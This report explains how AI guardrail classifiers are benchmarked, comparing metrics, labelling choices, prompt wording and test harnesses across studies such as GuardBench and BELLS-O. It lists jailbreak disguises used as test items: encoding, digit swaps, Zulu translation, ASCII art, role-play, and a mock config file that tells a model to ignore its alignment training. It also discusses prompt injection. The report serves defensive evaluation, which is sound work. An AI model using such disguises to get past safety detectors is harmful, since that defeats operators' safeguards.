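# Neutral benchmarks for AI guardrail classifiers, and combining the best detectors

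## What guardrail classifiers do and why they need a shared test

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and judges whether it is safe. Researchers also use the names guard model, safeguard and supervisor, but this report uses "detector" for all of them. A detector runs alongside the system it checks, usually a large language model (LLM) such as those behind commercial chatbots, and the surrounding software uses its verdict to let a message through or block it.

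Developers add detectors because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply when a user disguises the request. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested Tulu 2, an open chat model, with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts. Without a detector, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded. When the paper's own detector, also called WildGuard, checked both prompts and answers, 2.4% succeeded, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. The same attack-writing method produced the test prompts and part of the detector's training data, so the gain against unfamiliar attacks could well be smaller.

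### Where a detector sits and what it returns

Products run an input check, which reads the user's prompt before the main model does, an output check, which reads the model's answer before the user does, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, notes that blocking a prompt early saves the expense of running the main model, while an output check may force the product to hold text back until the check has finished.

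An example from the first version of Llama Guard, the detector that Meta released in December 2023, shows why a product might want to check both the user's input and the model's output. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The input check receives the question, a list of unsafe categories and an instruction to judge the user's message, and it returns "safe". The main model then answers that the user should steal one from the zoo. The output check receives the question and the answer, with an instruction to judge the agent's message, and it returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. The product can now withhold the answer, which would have reached the user with an input check alone. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one model that performs both checks, with only the wording of the instruction changed.

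That output contains a label and a category. The probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word also serves as a score. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* lists hosted services that grade severity from 0 to 7, classifiers that score each of a dozen harms separately, and detectors that mark the offending passage. To compare these products, a tester must first convert their outputs to "safe" or "unsafe".

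Detectors also face different threats. In a harmful request, the user openly asks for help with something dangerous, illegal or abusive. A jailbreak is a request worded to override the main model's instructions or safety training. A prompt injection places instructions in text that the model processes, whether in the user's message or in a document, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions.

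A product built for one threat can be nearly useless against another. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested several detectors on the market with plain harmful questions. One, LLM Guard, caught none in nine of eleven harm categories, although it recognised some elaborate jailbreaks. The team counts this as a failure because it regards misuse detection as a single general ability, but a buyer who only wanted a jailbreak detector might disagree. In the follow-up study, *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested each specialised product only on its primary task, which seems fairer to the products but leaves the buyer to work out which tasks remain uncovered.

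### Specialised detectors and generalist judges

A specialised detector is a model trained for safety classification, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. These models tend to be small. Qwen3Guard, for example, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A generalist judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted to classify a message.

It is not obvious that the special training helps. Bassani and Sanchez (2024), in *GuardBench*, found that Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model of about Llama Guard's size, often beat Llama Guard with no safety training beyond its prompt. Mariaccia and Segerie's group went further in 2025: six frontier LLMs, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, all outscored the five market products in the main comparison. GPT-4 led with 0.926 on the group's composite score, and the best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, reached 0.820. (NeMo in that test was itself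 GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so the line between the types is blurry.)

A year later, Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems and found that whether specialised detectors or generalist judges did better depended on the task. On ordinary harmful prompts, the best of each type showed no significant difference in detection. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version flagged 94.9% of them in 0.19 seconds each, and the general model gpt-oss-120b flagged 93.5% in 0.72 seconds each. On jailbreaks, the generalist judges raised far fewer false alarms, flagging a median of 14.2% of harmless prompts against 50.4% for the specialised detectors. On prompt injection, two specialised detectors outperformed every generalist judge, but the judges had been prompted to look for harm in general, not injection, which probably lowered their scores.

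### From verdicts to numbers

Any verdict has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the item is in fact unsafe and whether the detector flags it. Take an invented test set of 1,000 items, 200 of them unsafe:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 200 |
| Safe items | 60 (false positives, or false alarms) | 740 (true negatives) | 800 |

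The usual measures follow from these counts.

- Detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the detector flags: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- False-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 60 / 800 = 7.5%. Some sources give the complement, specificity, here 92.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 180 / 240 = 75%.
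- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A detector that flagged all 1,000 items would have a perfect detection rate but a precision of 20%, so its F1 would be 0.33. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are unsafe, so F1 does too.

Some detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. If someone raises the threshold in the example so that the detector flags 150 unsafe items and 16 safe ones, the detection rate falls to 75% and the false-positive rate to 2%, but F1 remains 0.82. The threshold or mode at which a detector runs is called its operating point. A clinical tool would probably accept the extra false alarms at the lower threshold to avoid misses, while an app for writing fiction would not. Artificial Analysis reports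 detection rate and specificity alongside F1 because F1 alone does not distinguish between these two operating points.

Users can switch Qwen3Guard between a strict mode, which treats content it labels "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of about 5,000 real prompts to a public chatbot demo, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set that applies a stricter standard of harm, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode.

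The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets, marked with an asterisk because it uses the better mode on each set. A deployer can rarely choose this way, because live traffic isn't labeled with the policy that applies. With the mode fixed, the average in the same table is 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. The rival PolyGuard averages 87.0, so Qwen3Guard leads it only when the better mode is chosen for each set after testing.

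### Why scores from different papers do not compare

The same problem runs through the literature because each paper defines harm in its own way. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Llama Guard led by 0.945 to 0.764 on Meta's own test prompts but trailed slightly on OpenAI's test set, 0.847 to 0.856. Part of its lead on Meta's prompts came from the category of guns and illegal weapons, where OpenAI's service scored 0.035. None of that service's eleven categories is about weapons. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a standard list of harms makes comparison hard. Rao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a rival may score lower on their test set merely because the rival's makers define harm differently.

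Even careful readers may disagree with a prompt's label. The Qwen developers found WildGuard well matched to Aegis but overly restrictive on OpenAI's set. They suggest that some test builders let borderline prompts pass because they expect the main model to answer safely, while others want those prompts blocked. A detector cannot satisfy both groups with one setting.

The text of the instructions matters as much as the items. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced Mistral's moderation policy with another detector's, which covered much the same harms in different words, the same model's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.415 to 0.671. A team that compares its new detector with a generalist judge can therefore sway the result considerably, even unintentionally, by how much effort it puts into the judge's prompt.

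The same detector sometimes gets different scores even on the same data. The table below compares F1 scores on ToxicChat, on a scale of 100, from the WildGuard and GuardBench papers. The Defensive and Permissive versions are Llama Guard models that another team trained further on a strict and a lenient policy, respectively.

| Detector | Rao and colleagues | Bassani and Sanchez |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 56.1 |
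| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 73.0 | 67.8 |

The Defensive version's score drops by more than twelve points from one paper to the other, and its lead over plain Llama Guard shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.6. Differences in the prompts, the handling of answers or the copy of the data could each explain this. Two papers can also have different numbers for nearly the same result. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 unsafe prompts, Llama Guard has an F1 of 93.0 in one paper and a detection rate of 0.860 in the other. Because a set with no safe prompts allows no false alarms, precision is always perfect, and an F1 of 93.0 works out to 87 prompts caught, compared with 86 in the other paper.

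Two steps in the software can also change scores. The first is translating a detector's labels when they do not fit the test's. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces a small new detector and compares it with competing products, using its developers' own mapping of those products' labels to safe and unsafe. One of the products is Qwen3Guard, whose score on ToxicChat changes by about 14 points depending on whether its "controversial" label counts as safe or unsafe. The second step is running the harness, the program that feeds items to each detector and interprets the replies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces another new detector, reports precision of 0.689 from one harness and 0.568 from another on the same 945 responses. So few of the responses were harmful that fifteen extra false alarms and one extra miss account for the drop.

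### Shared tests, and three questions about neutrality

A shared test removes much of this by giving every detector the same items, rules and conditions. The main steps so far are:

- December 2023: Meta releases the first Llama Guard.
- June 2024: the Allen Institute for AI and its partners release WildGuard, with a public test set, WildGuardTest.
- November 2024: GuardBench, which Mariaccia and colleagues call the first public and independent benchmark of detectors.
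- 2025: the BELLS benchmark of market products (July), as well as CircleGuardBench and the AI Guardrails Index.
- 2026: BELLS-O, *TRACE* (2026) and *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026).

A shared test is neutral only if someone with no stake in which detector wins controls its items, rules and runs. Readers can check this by asking who chose the items, who ran the detectors, and who paid or stood to gain. For the main results in the Llama Guard paper, the answer to all three questions is Meta, whose in-house staff also labelled the company's test set. Two researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled GuardBench from mostly public datasets and ran the detectors themselves, and none of the models they compared was the Commission's own.

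Most cases fall in between. Artificial Analysis ran the detectors itself, published every prompt and used datasets from outside the firm. It describes the analysis as independent, but did the work "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose detectors appear in the ranking. The makers of WildGuardTest, one of its three datasets, also have a detector in the table, so an outside tester can still end up using a competitor's definition of harm. The AI Guardrails Index is less neutral, because a guardrail vendor publishes it and, according to Waibl and colleagues, the vendor's own products lead most of the categories. That could equally be because the products are good or because the vendor tuned them on similar items, and an outsider can't tell which from the scores.

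## Choosing and labelling the test items

The builder of a test has to decide which harms to cover, where to get the items, who judges whether an item is unsafe, what the safe items look like, and how many labels a person should check. GuardBench and BELLS-O differ greatly in these choices. GuardBench pools datasets that other researchers had published, while BELLS-O uses mostly items made by its own team.

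### GuardBench: pooling existing datasets

Bassani and Sanchez began with more than 100 datasets on language-model safety, which they found through a literature review and an online catalogue called SafetyPrompts. They kept a dataset if it met these conditions:

- It contains chats between users and AI assistants, or questions, instructions and other text that could serve as a prompt.
- Its labels concern harms that people in the field generally recognise.
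- It is public, on GitHub or Hugging Face, under a permissive licence.
- It is in English.

They left out posts from social networks and forums, because people write differently there and because such datasets mostly cover hate and discrimination. They also left out multiple-choice tests, text-completion sets and anything behind a password. From jailbreak datasets they took the harmful requests but not the jailbreak text around them. They rejected datasets labelled by an automated tool, which seems right, since scoring a detector against such labels measures how far it agrees with another detector.

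That left 35 datasets. They categorised harms differently, and some had no categories, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to "safe" or "unsafe". A buyer can compare scores between datasets but cannot look up a score for one category, such as privacy, across the whole benchmark.

The labels also differ in how they were made. In 23 of the final 40 datasets, people labelled the items by hand. In 13, the labels follow from how the dataset was built. For example, if a researcher asked a language model for harmful questions, every question it wrote counts as unsafe. The remaining four are translations, which mix the two kinds of label. Safe items are scarce, and 19 of the 28 English prompt sets contain none. In the other nine, the unsafe share ranges from 7% in ToxicChat to 69% in HateCheck, a set of hate-speech templates.

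Bassani and Sanchez made five of the 40 datasets themselves. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers graded roughly 100 prompts per language and rated the translations above four out of five on average. These ratings give some assurance about the wording, but a slur or a veiled threat could lose its force in a fluent translation and keep its "unsafe" label. The fifth dataset, UnsafeQA, has about 22,000 answers to unsafe prompts. Bassani and Sanchez instructed an uncensored model to answer either helpfully and safely or harmfully, labelled each answer according to the instruction, and checked a sample by hand.

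### BELLS-O: building new items

Waibl and colleagues found existing lists of harms too long (one has over 50 categories), too patchy, or lopsided, with several entries for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. Their own list has 11 categories. Three come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. The other eight come from a review of published lists: hate speech, illegal activities, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, harm to minors, and "integrity and quality", which covers cheating, plagiarism and spam.

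The input set has 1,400 prompts, with 100 in each category and 300 harmless ones. For each category, the team planned to write 30 prompts by hand, take 40 from published datasets and generate 30 with a model, so that no single author or source would dominate. The mix differs in two categories, harm to minors and "integrity and quality", because the team found too few published prompts for either and declined on ethical grounds to write prompts about harm to minors. Across the categories, the totals are therefore 300 hand-written, 420 external and 380 synthetic prompts.

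The input test included both hand-written and published prompts, and all 24 detectors caught a smaller share of the hand-written ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 52.0% of the hand-written prompts and 80.6% of the published ones, while Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 91.0% and 97.9%. The published prompts may be blunter, or some detectors may have been trained on them. Either way, a benchmark made up mostly of published sets might overstate how well the detectors work.

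An uncensored version of a Mistral model wrote about 60 candidate synthetic prompts for most categories. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best 40, and the authors chose 30 of those. Another model then reworded them to hide the generator's style, which had apparently helped a related detector. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the detectors under test, and it did 19.6 points better on the synthetic prompts than on the rest, the largest gap of any system. Haiku could have produced this gap by picking prompts it recognised as harmful, but it still finished near the bottom.

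Two authors approved every input prompt and kept only clear cases. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it also makes the safe items easy to classify correctly. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline prompts to cause false alarms in both specialised detectors and generalist judges, but they did not measure this.

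Few people publish harmful answers, so the team generated them to test output checks. An uncensored model was instructed to answer the input prompts as harmfully as possible, and a second model reworded the answers. This produced 1,300 pairs of prompt and answer, 1,000 of them harmful. The set has no hate speech because those prompts are mostly statements, and a model tends to agree with them without adding anything new. Quality control was thinner for this set. One author read 20 harmful pairs per category, or 200 of the 1,000, and the team confirmed the 300 harmless pairs by hand. Even if that author found no errors, up to about 1.5% of the harmful labels could be wrong at the 95% confidence level. No independent annotators labelled the synthetic items, so there is no agreement rate.

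For jailbreaks, the team took 720 of its own prompts, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, and disguised each in nine ways, drawing on 13 techniques. Some techniques alter the text itself, for example by encoding it, swapping letters for digits, translating it into Zulu or drawing it in ASCII characters. Others place the request inside a role-play or an invented emergency, or hide it among innocent questions and answers. Translation failed for 74 items, leaving 6,406. A second set comes from BET, an outside tool that combines several such techniques in one prompt. This set has 9,069 items but only 11 underlying requests, one of them harmless. The team also added two public jailbreak sets and two public prompt-injection sets. It left out attacks that an algorithm had optimised against one model, because a detector should stop dangerous requests whether or not they would have worked on that model.

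### GuardSet-X: labels from published policies

In both designs, researchers decide what counts as harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its definitions from rules that organisations had already published. The benchmark is also called GuardSet-X and PolyGuard, and is unrelated to the PolyGuard detector.

The team built a software agent that collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU AI Act. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from them and grouped these into more than 400 risk categories. For each rule, a weakly aligned or uncensored model wrote examples that break it. The team then used another prompt to turn each example into a safe counterpart on the same topic that complies with the rule. Including variations in format,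 such as multi-turn conversations, and some added attacks, the set has over 100,000 items.

Anyone who disputes a label in this set can look up the rule and argue about whether the item breaks it, whereas an "unsafe" label in a pooled dataset may rest only on the builder's intention. The safe twins are also much more likely to cause false alarms than BELLS-O's everyday requests, because a detector that reacts to the topic alone will flag both items in a pair.

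Scores depend heavily on the domain. Among the 19 detectors that Kang and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on the EU AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B reaches 90.4 on finance but only 63.8 on code. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety gets 20.2 on messaging platforms and zero on finance. The zero seems to reflect the limited range of harms the service covers. When Waibl and colleagues ran the same service once on their input set, it caught at least 90% of the prompts on hate speech, sexual content and self-harm but only 7% of those on cyber offences.

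This approach also has weaknesses. Most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Each item's label comes from the instruction given to the model that generated it, so a misread rule would invalidate every item written from it. It is also unclear whether a company's code of conduct for its staff should determine which prompts its chatbot blocks.

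### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

A single labelling rule can determine which detector looks best. BELLS-O's jailbreak sets include harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. Waibl and colleagues label the disguised harmless requests as harmless because they want to test for harmful intent, not suspicious form. Under that rule, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, has the highest detection rate of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test (95.3%) but also by far the highest false-positive rate (81.9%).

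The 81.9% is an average over three sets: 53.6% on the team's own set, 95.9% on BET and 96.2% on WildJailbreak, a public set from the Allen Institute. All of BET's 836 harmless items wrap the same sentence, so one of the three figures depends on how Lakera Guard treats a single request. The WildJailbreak result is more informative. Lakera Guard flagged 99.0% of that set's harmful items and 96.2% of its harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

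The table below sets Lakera Guard beside GPT-5.2, a generalist judge with nearly the same detection rate on plain prompts.

| Share of items flagged | Lakera Guard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plain | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| Harmful request in a wrapper | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Harmless request in a wrapper | 81.9% | 15.9% |
| Harmless request, plain | 20.3% | 0.3% |

If the wrapper itself counts as the attack, every wrapped item becomes unsafe, and Lakera Guard's false positives on these items become correct detections. Recalculating from the published rates for each set gives it a detection rate of about 94%. GPT-5.2's rate would fall from 90.5% to about 84%, because each wrapped harmless request it correctly let through would now count as a miss. Lakera Guard's lead would double to about ten points. Its worst result, the false positive rate on wrapped harmless requests, would disappear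 because these sets would contain no safe items. Its 20.3% false positive rate on plain harmless prompts would remain.

The wrapper rule would not give every specialised detector a good score. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, flagged 53.5% of the harmful items in the team's own jailbreak set and 52.3% of the harmless ones. Under either rule, it would miss almost half of the items it should flag.

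The argument for judging intent is that blocking a harmless request protects nobody. People write role-plays, paste encoded text and ask questions in Zulu for ordinary reasons, and a product that refuses these requests loses users. Under the wrapper rule, a detector could also score well by matching surface patterns, regardless of what the requests mean.

A security team could reasonably prefer to label by the wrapper. Someone who tells a model to ignore its safety training is trying to get round the operator's controls, whatever the request inside, and may be testing the wrapper before using it for a worse request. In a long conversation, the wrapper may come several turns before the harmful request, and a detector that checks each message separately can't connect the two. The wrapper rule is the natural choice for prompt injection, because an instruction planted in a document is unauthorised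 even if it asks for something trivial.

Whether a harmless request should count as an attack depends largely on its wrapper. One of BELLS-O's techniques hides the request in a mock configuration file, and the printed example tells the model to ignore its alignment training. The median generalist judge flagged 43.5% of the harmless requests in this category, although the judges' instructions were only to judge whether the prompt was harmful. For translated requests and nonsense suffixes, the median was zero.Benchmarks should probably label an explicit order to drop the rules as an attack, but not a translation alone, rather than treat all 13 techniques the same way. Failing that, testers can publish all four rates, as in the table above, and let buyers apply their own rule.

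### A missed harm or a different policy

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open detectors on 79,331 items and report that some miss up to 75% of unsafe content. GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open safety classifier from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, had the 75% miss rate. But in BELLS-O, the same model caught 89.0% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones.

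When a detector lets through an item that the test labels unsafe, it may have failed to recognise something its own policy forbids (a missed harm), or only the test's policy may forbid the item (a policy mismatch). An overall detection rate counts both as failures, so interpreting it requires checking what the test counts as unsafe.

RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments for studying toxic language in models, supplied 31,583 of the 43,393 unsafe items and all 35,938 safe items. Perspective, an automated tool, had scored these fragments for qualities such as profanity, insult and threat. Harsh and colleagues counted a fragment as unsafe if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5. GuardBench excludes this dataset because it is a text-completion set and because its labels are machine-made. Each score is also the average for a fragment and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say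 that they tested only prompts. If the detectors did not receive the continuations, some labels depend partly on text outside their input.

Another 11,553 unsafe items come from BeaverTails, where people labelled pairs of questions and answers. GuardBench uses it to test how well detectors judge answers, so the same doubt arises if the detectors here read only the questions. Only 257 items come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of openly harmful requests. Harsh and colleagues had removed requests about cybercrime and illegal goods from these two sets, and items about terrorism and weapons from BeaverTails, because they class these topics as security rather than safety.

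The detection rates by source, in per cent, show how much this mixture matters:

| Detector | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | RealToxicityPrompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 100.0 | 54.5 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| EthicalEye | 6.8 | 23.4 | 30.8 | 71.5 | 60.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80.6 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 24.9 |

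GPT-OSS Safeguard missed about 32,600 items. Roughly 25,200 were RealToxicityPrompts fragments, 7,400 were from BeaverTails, and 46 were openly harmful requests. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 7 of the 103 HarmBench requests, while Llama Guard 4 caught 95. EthicalEye still ranks four places higher overall because it is good at spotting rude text. This ranking would badly mislead anyone choosing a detector to stop dangerous requests.

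GPT-OSS Safeguard still has weaknesses. It missed nearly a fifth of the openly harmful requests and caught only 61% of the items on suicide and self-harm, compared with 99% for a detector called MD-Judge. It also takes its policy from the prompt, and Harsh and colleagues supplied one for each category, so any mismatch in its case is between their policy wording and their labels. Some of its misses on BeaverTails are surely real errors, but the headline figure mostly measures disagreement with Perspective about offensive text.

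Qwen3Guard came first because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the detector would have come tenth, with a detection rate of 46.8%. The share of unsafe items also depends on the cut-off, which they set at 0.5. It would be 91% with a cut-off of 0.3 and only 24% with 0.7. The three leading detectors keep their order at every cut-off, which supports the ranking but not the rates. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own table F1 peaks at 0.4 for all five leading detectors.

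The safe items have the same problem, since many may lie just below the cut-off. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of them, while its larger version flagged none of BELLS-O's 300 everyday requests. Neither figure predicts how often Qwen3Guard would interrupt users of a real product.

### Doubtful labels in public datasets

Public datasets also contain labels that nobody has verified. In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, one of the jailbreak sets in BELLS-O, includes "regular" prompts that could have served as safe items. Waibl and colleagues left them out because no one had confirmed that they were harmless, so they report no false-positive rate for that set. GPT-5.2 flagged 32.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts labelled harmless, compared with 7.8% of the team's own harmless wrapped prompts. We can't tell from these rates alone whether WildJailbreak is harder or some of its prompts are mislabelled.

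Careful selection doesn't remove the problem. Waibl and colleagues' representative examples include a question about how to avoid being recognised at an orgy. It is labelled as harmful sexual content in a set that is supposed to exclude borderline cases, though it mentions nothing illegal or non-consensual and many products would answer it. Another example is a question about how to exploit a colleague's ignorance of technology to steal his ideas. It falls under integrity and quality, which has the lowest average detection rate of any category, 65.7%, compared with 90.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some of those misses probably reflect differences of opinion about what a detector should block.

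A few items with disputable labels can affect the top of a ranking. On BELLS-O's input set, Qwen3Guard scores 94.9% and Granite Guardian 93.1%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 20 prompts out of 1,100. The significance test assumes every label is correct, so it doesn't account for the possibility that 20 of them are open to dispute.

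## Running very different detectors under the same conditions

Once the items have labels, a tester needs a verdict on each item from every detector, but detectors take different inputs. OpenAI's moderation service takes only the text. WildGuard takes a template with slots for the user's message and the assistant's answer, and it returns three judgements, only one of which is about the message. GPT-OSS Safeguard takes a written policy along with the text. The tester therefore has to decide what prompt each detector receives, whose policy it applies, how to turn its output into "safe" or "unsafe", and what to do when the output contains no verdict.

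### Four ways of prompting

Artificial Analysis sent the same 7,232 prompts to every detector in its June 2026 comparison, run in partnership with NVIDIA. Of these, 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, a hand-written set that includes 250 safe prompts containing words common in unsafe requests. The firm scored only prompts and left the answer slot empty in any template that had one. It tried to run each detector as its makers document, which led to four setups.

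| Arrangement | Detectors | Source of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Native: the detector's own template or API, with nothing added | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service | Vendor |
| Prompt template that the vendor publishes | Two other NVIDIA detectors, WildGuard | Vendor |
| Policy supplied by the tester | GPT-OSS Safeguard (two sizes), Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma 9B | Artificial Analysis |
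| Tester's own classifier prompt | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Left to the model |

The detectors classify the same items by different rules. NVIDIA's template for one of its detectors lists 23 categories, including profanity and unauthorized advice. A rude but harmless message could violate that policy even though it is labeled safe in the test.

A policy written by the tester can help a detector. The policy for GPT-OSS Safeguard lists nine kinds of harm, exempts sensitive topics raised for education, news, fiction or prevention, and gives six worked examples. One example is a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, marked safe. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to be mistaken for harmful ones in the same way, so the exemption probably raises the detector's score on XSTest, although the firm kept dataset names and labels out of every prompt. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma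 received similar exemptions, but the detectors in native mode received no extra text.

The firm replaced the four policy categories that ShieldGemma's makers advertise with one broad guideline covering everything from explosives to fraud and privacy abuse, which may have hurt ShieldGemma more than it helped. The firm notes that this makes the task broader, not easier. A guideline that is too narrow could do just as much harm. In BELLS-O, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma caught 58% of the prompts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and 52% of those on physical harm, but only 3% of the hate speech and none of the prompts on cyber offences or privacy. That pattern might be due as much to a guideline about physical danger as to the model.

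The supplied policies also differ. Only Granite Guardian's policy mentions jailbreak attempts, which it includes as content to flag. The two gpt-oss models received much less guidance than GPT-OSS Safeguard. Their prompt was a short instruction to decide whether a text safety guardrail should block the content, with no list of harms, exemptions or examples. If GPT-OSS Safeguard beats gpt-oss-20b, the reason may be the policy text rather than the safety training. Running both models with both prompts would separate the two explanations. Artificial Analysis reasonably labels the gpt-oss rows exploratory.

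The headline score is the plain average of the F1 scores on the three sets. This keeps ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from dominating the score. But XSTest counts for a third of the score with only 6% of the prompts, so any help from the exemptions there has a large effect.

### How far the wording moves a score

Waibl and colleagues ran specialised detectors in their native formats. They gave every generalist judge the same short prompt, asking whether the text is harmful and requesting a 1 or a 0. They had tried two longer prompts on four models, one written like a moderation policy and one that added their 11 harm categories. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of all 1,400 input prompts that each model classified correctly.

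| Model | Short prompt | Policy-style prompt | Policy-style with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 19.4 points with the short prompt and by 1.6 with the policy-style one. The team kept the short prompt because it doesn't steer models towards the benchmark's own categories, and acknowledges that this understates what Sonnet can do. Letting each model use its best prompt would be fairer to Sonnet, but only if the tester chose the prompts on items outside the test set, and this trial used the test set itself.

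Specialised detectors can be sensitive to wording too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five of them with seven prompt styles: a minimal generic one and those of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Nemotron and Prompt Guard. Each of the 35 combinations covered the same 1,445 prompts, 935 of which a detector should flag. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

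| Detector | Own style | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

No detector did best with its own style. For the top two this means little, because differences of about half a point also appear between Young's main run and this one. ShieldGemma's results vary far more than that across styles. It ranks third of the five with Prompt Guard's style and last with the generic one. Even its best result is less than five points above the 64.7% that a detector would get by flagging everything.

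Young interprets the two leaders' stability as a sign that they understand harm rather than the structure of a prompt, but results from five detectors are weak evidence for that. Qwen3Guard also comes with a chat template that supplies its own instructions. If the harness applied that template every time, the seven styles may have made little difference to the model's input.

Settings other than wording also matter. Waibl and colleagues compared their current results on harmful prompts with a single run from about six months earlier. The detection rate had risen by 9.0 points for ThinkGuard, a detector that writes out its reasoning, and fallen by 6.5 points for ShieldGemma 2B. Both are downloadable models that the team ran on rented hardware, so a vendor can't have updated them between runs. Five repetitions of the current set-up gave almost identical results for each model, which rules out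 chance and makes a change in the set-up the likely cause.

### From an answer to a verdict

CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind BELLS-O, publishes the harness. Its documentation, *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, describes a common interface for downloaded models, hosted services and software libraries. Each detector needs a few small functions called mappers. One puts the test item into the form the detector expects, for example by wrapping it in a chat template. For a hosted service, other mappers build the request and add the access key. The last mapper reads the raw output and returns true or false for the task, either content moderation or jailbreak detection.

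For each prompt, the evaluator saves a file containing the raw output, the time taken, the verdict and the correct answer. Anyone who disagrees with a mapper's rule can then rescore the saved outputs under a different one without running the detector again.

Writing the last mapper can require a substantial judgement. WildGuard and three other detectors in BELLS-O return separate labels for the request and the response, so on the output set Waibl and colleagues score only the response label. Otherwise a detector that flagged the request could get credit for catching a harmful response it had labelled safe.

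Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is harder to map, because the mapper has to choose between strict and loose mode. This choice in effect sets a threshold. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and possibly more, so its detection and false-positive rates are at least as high.

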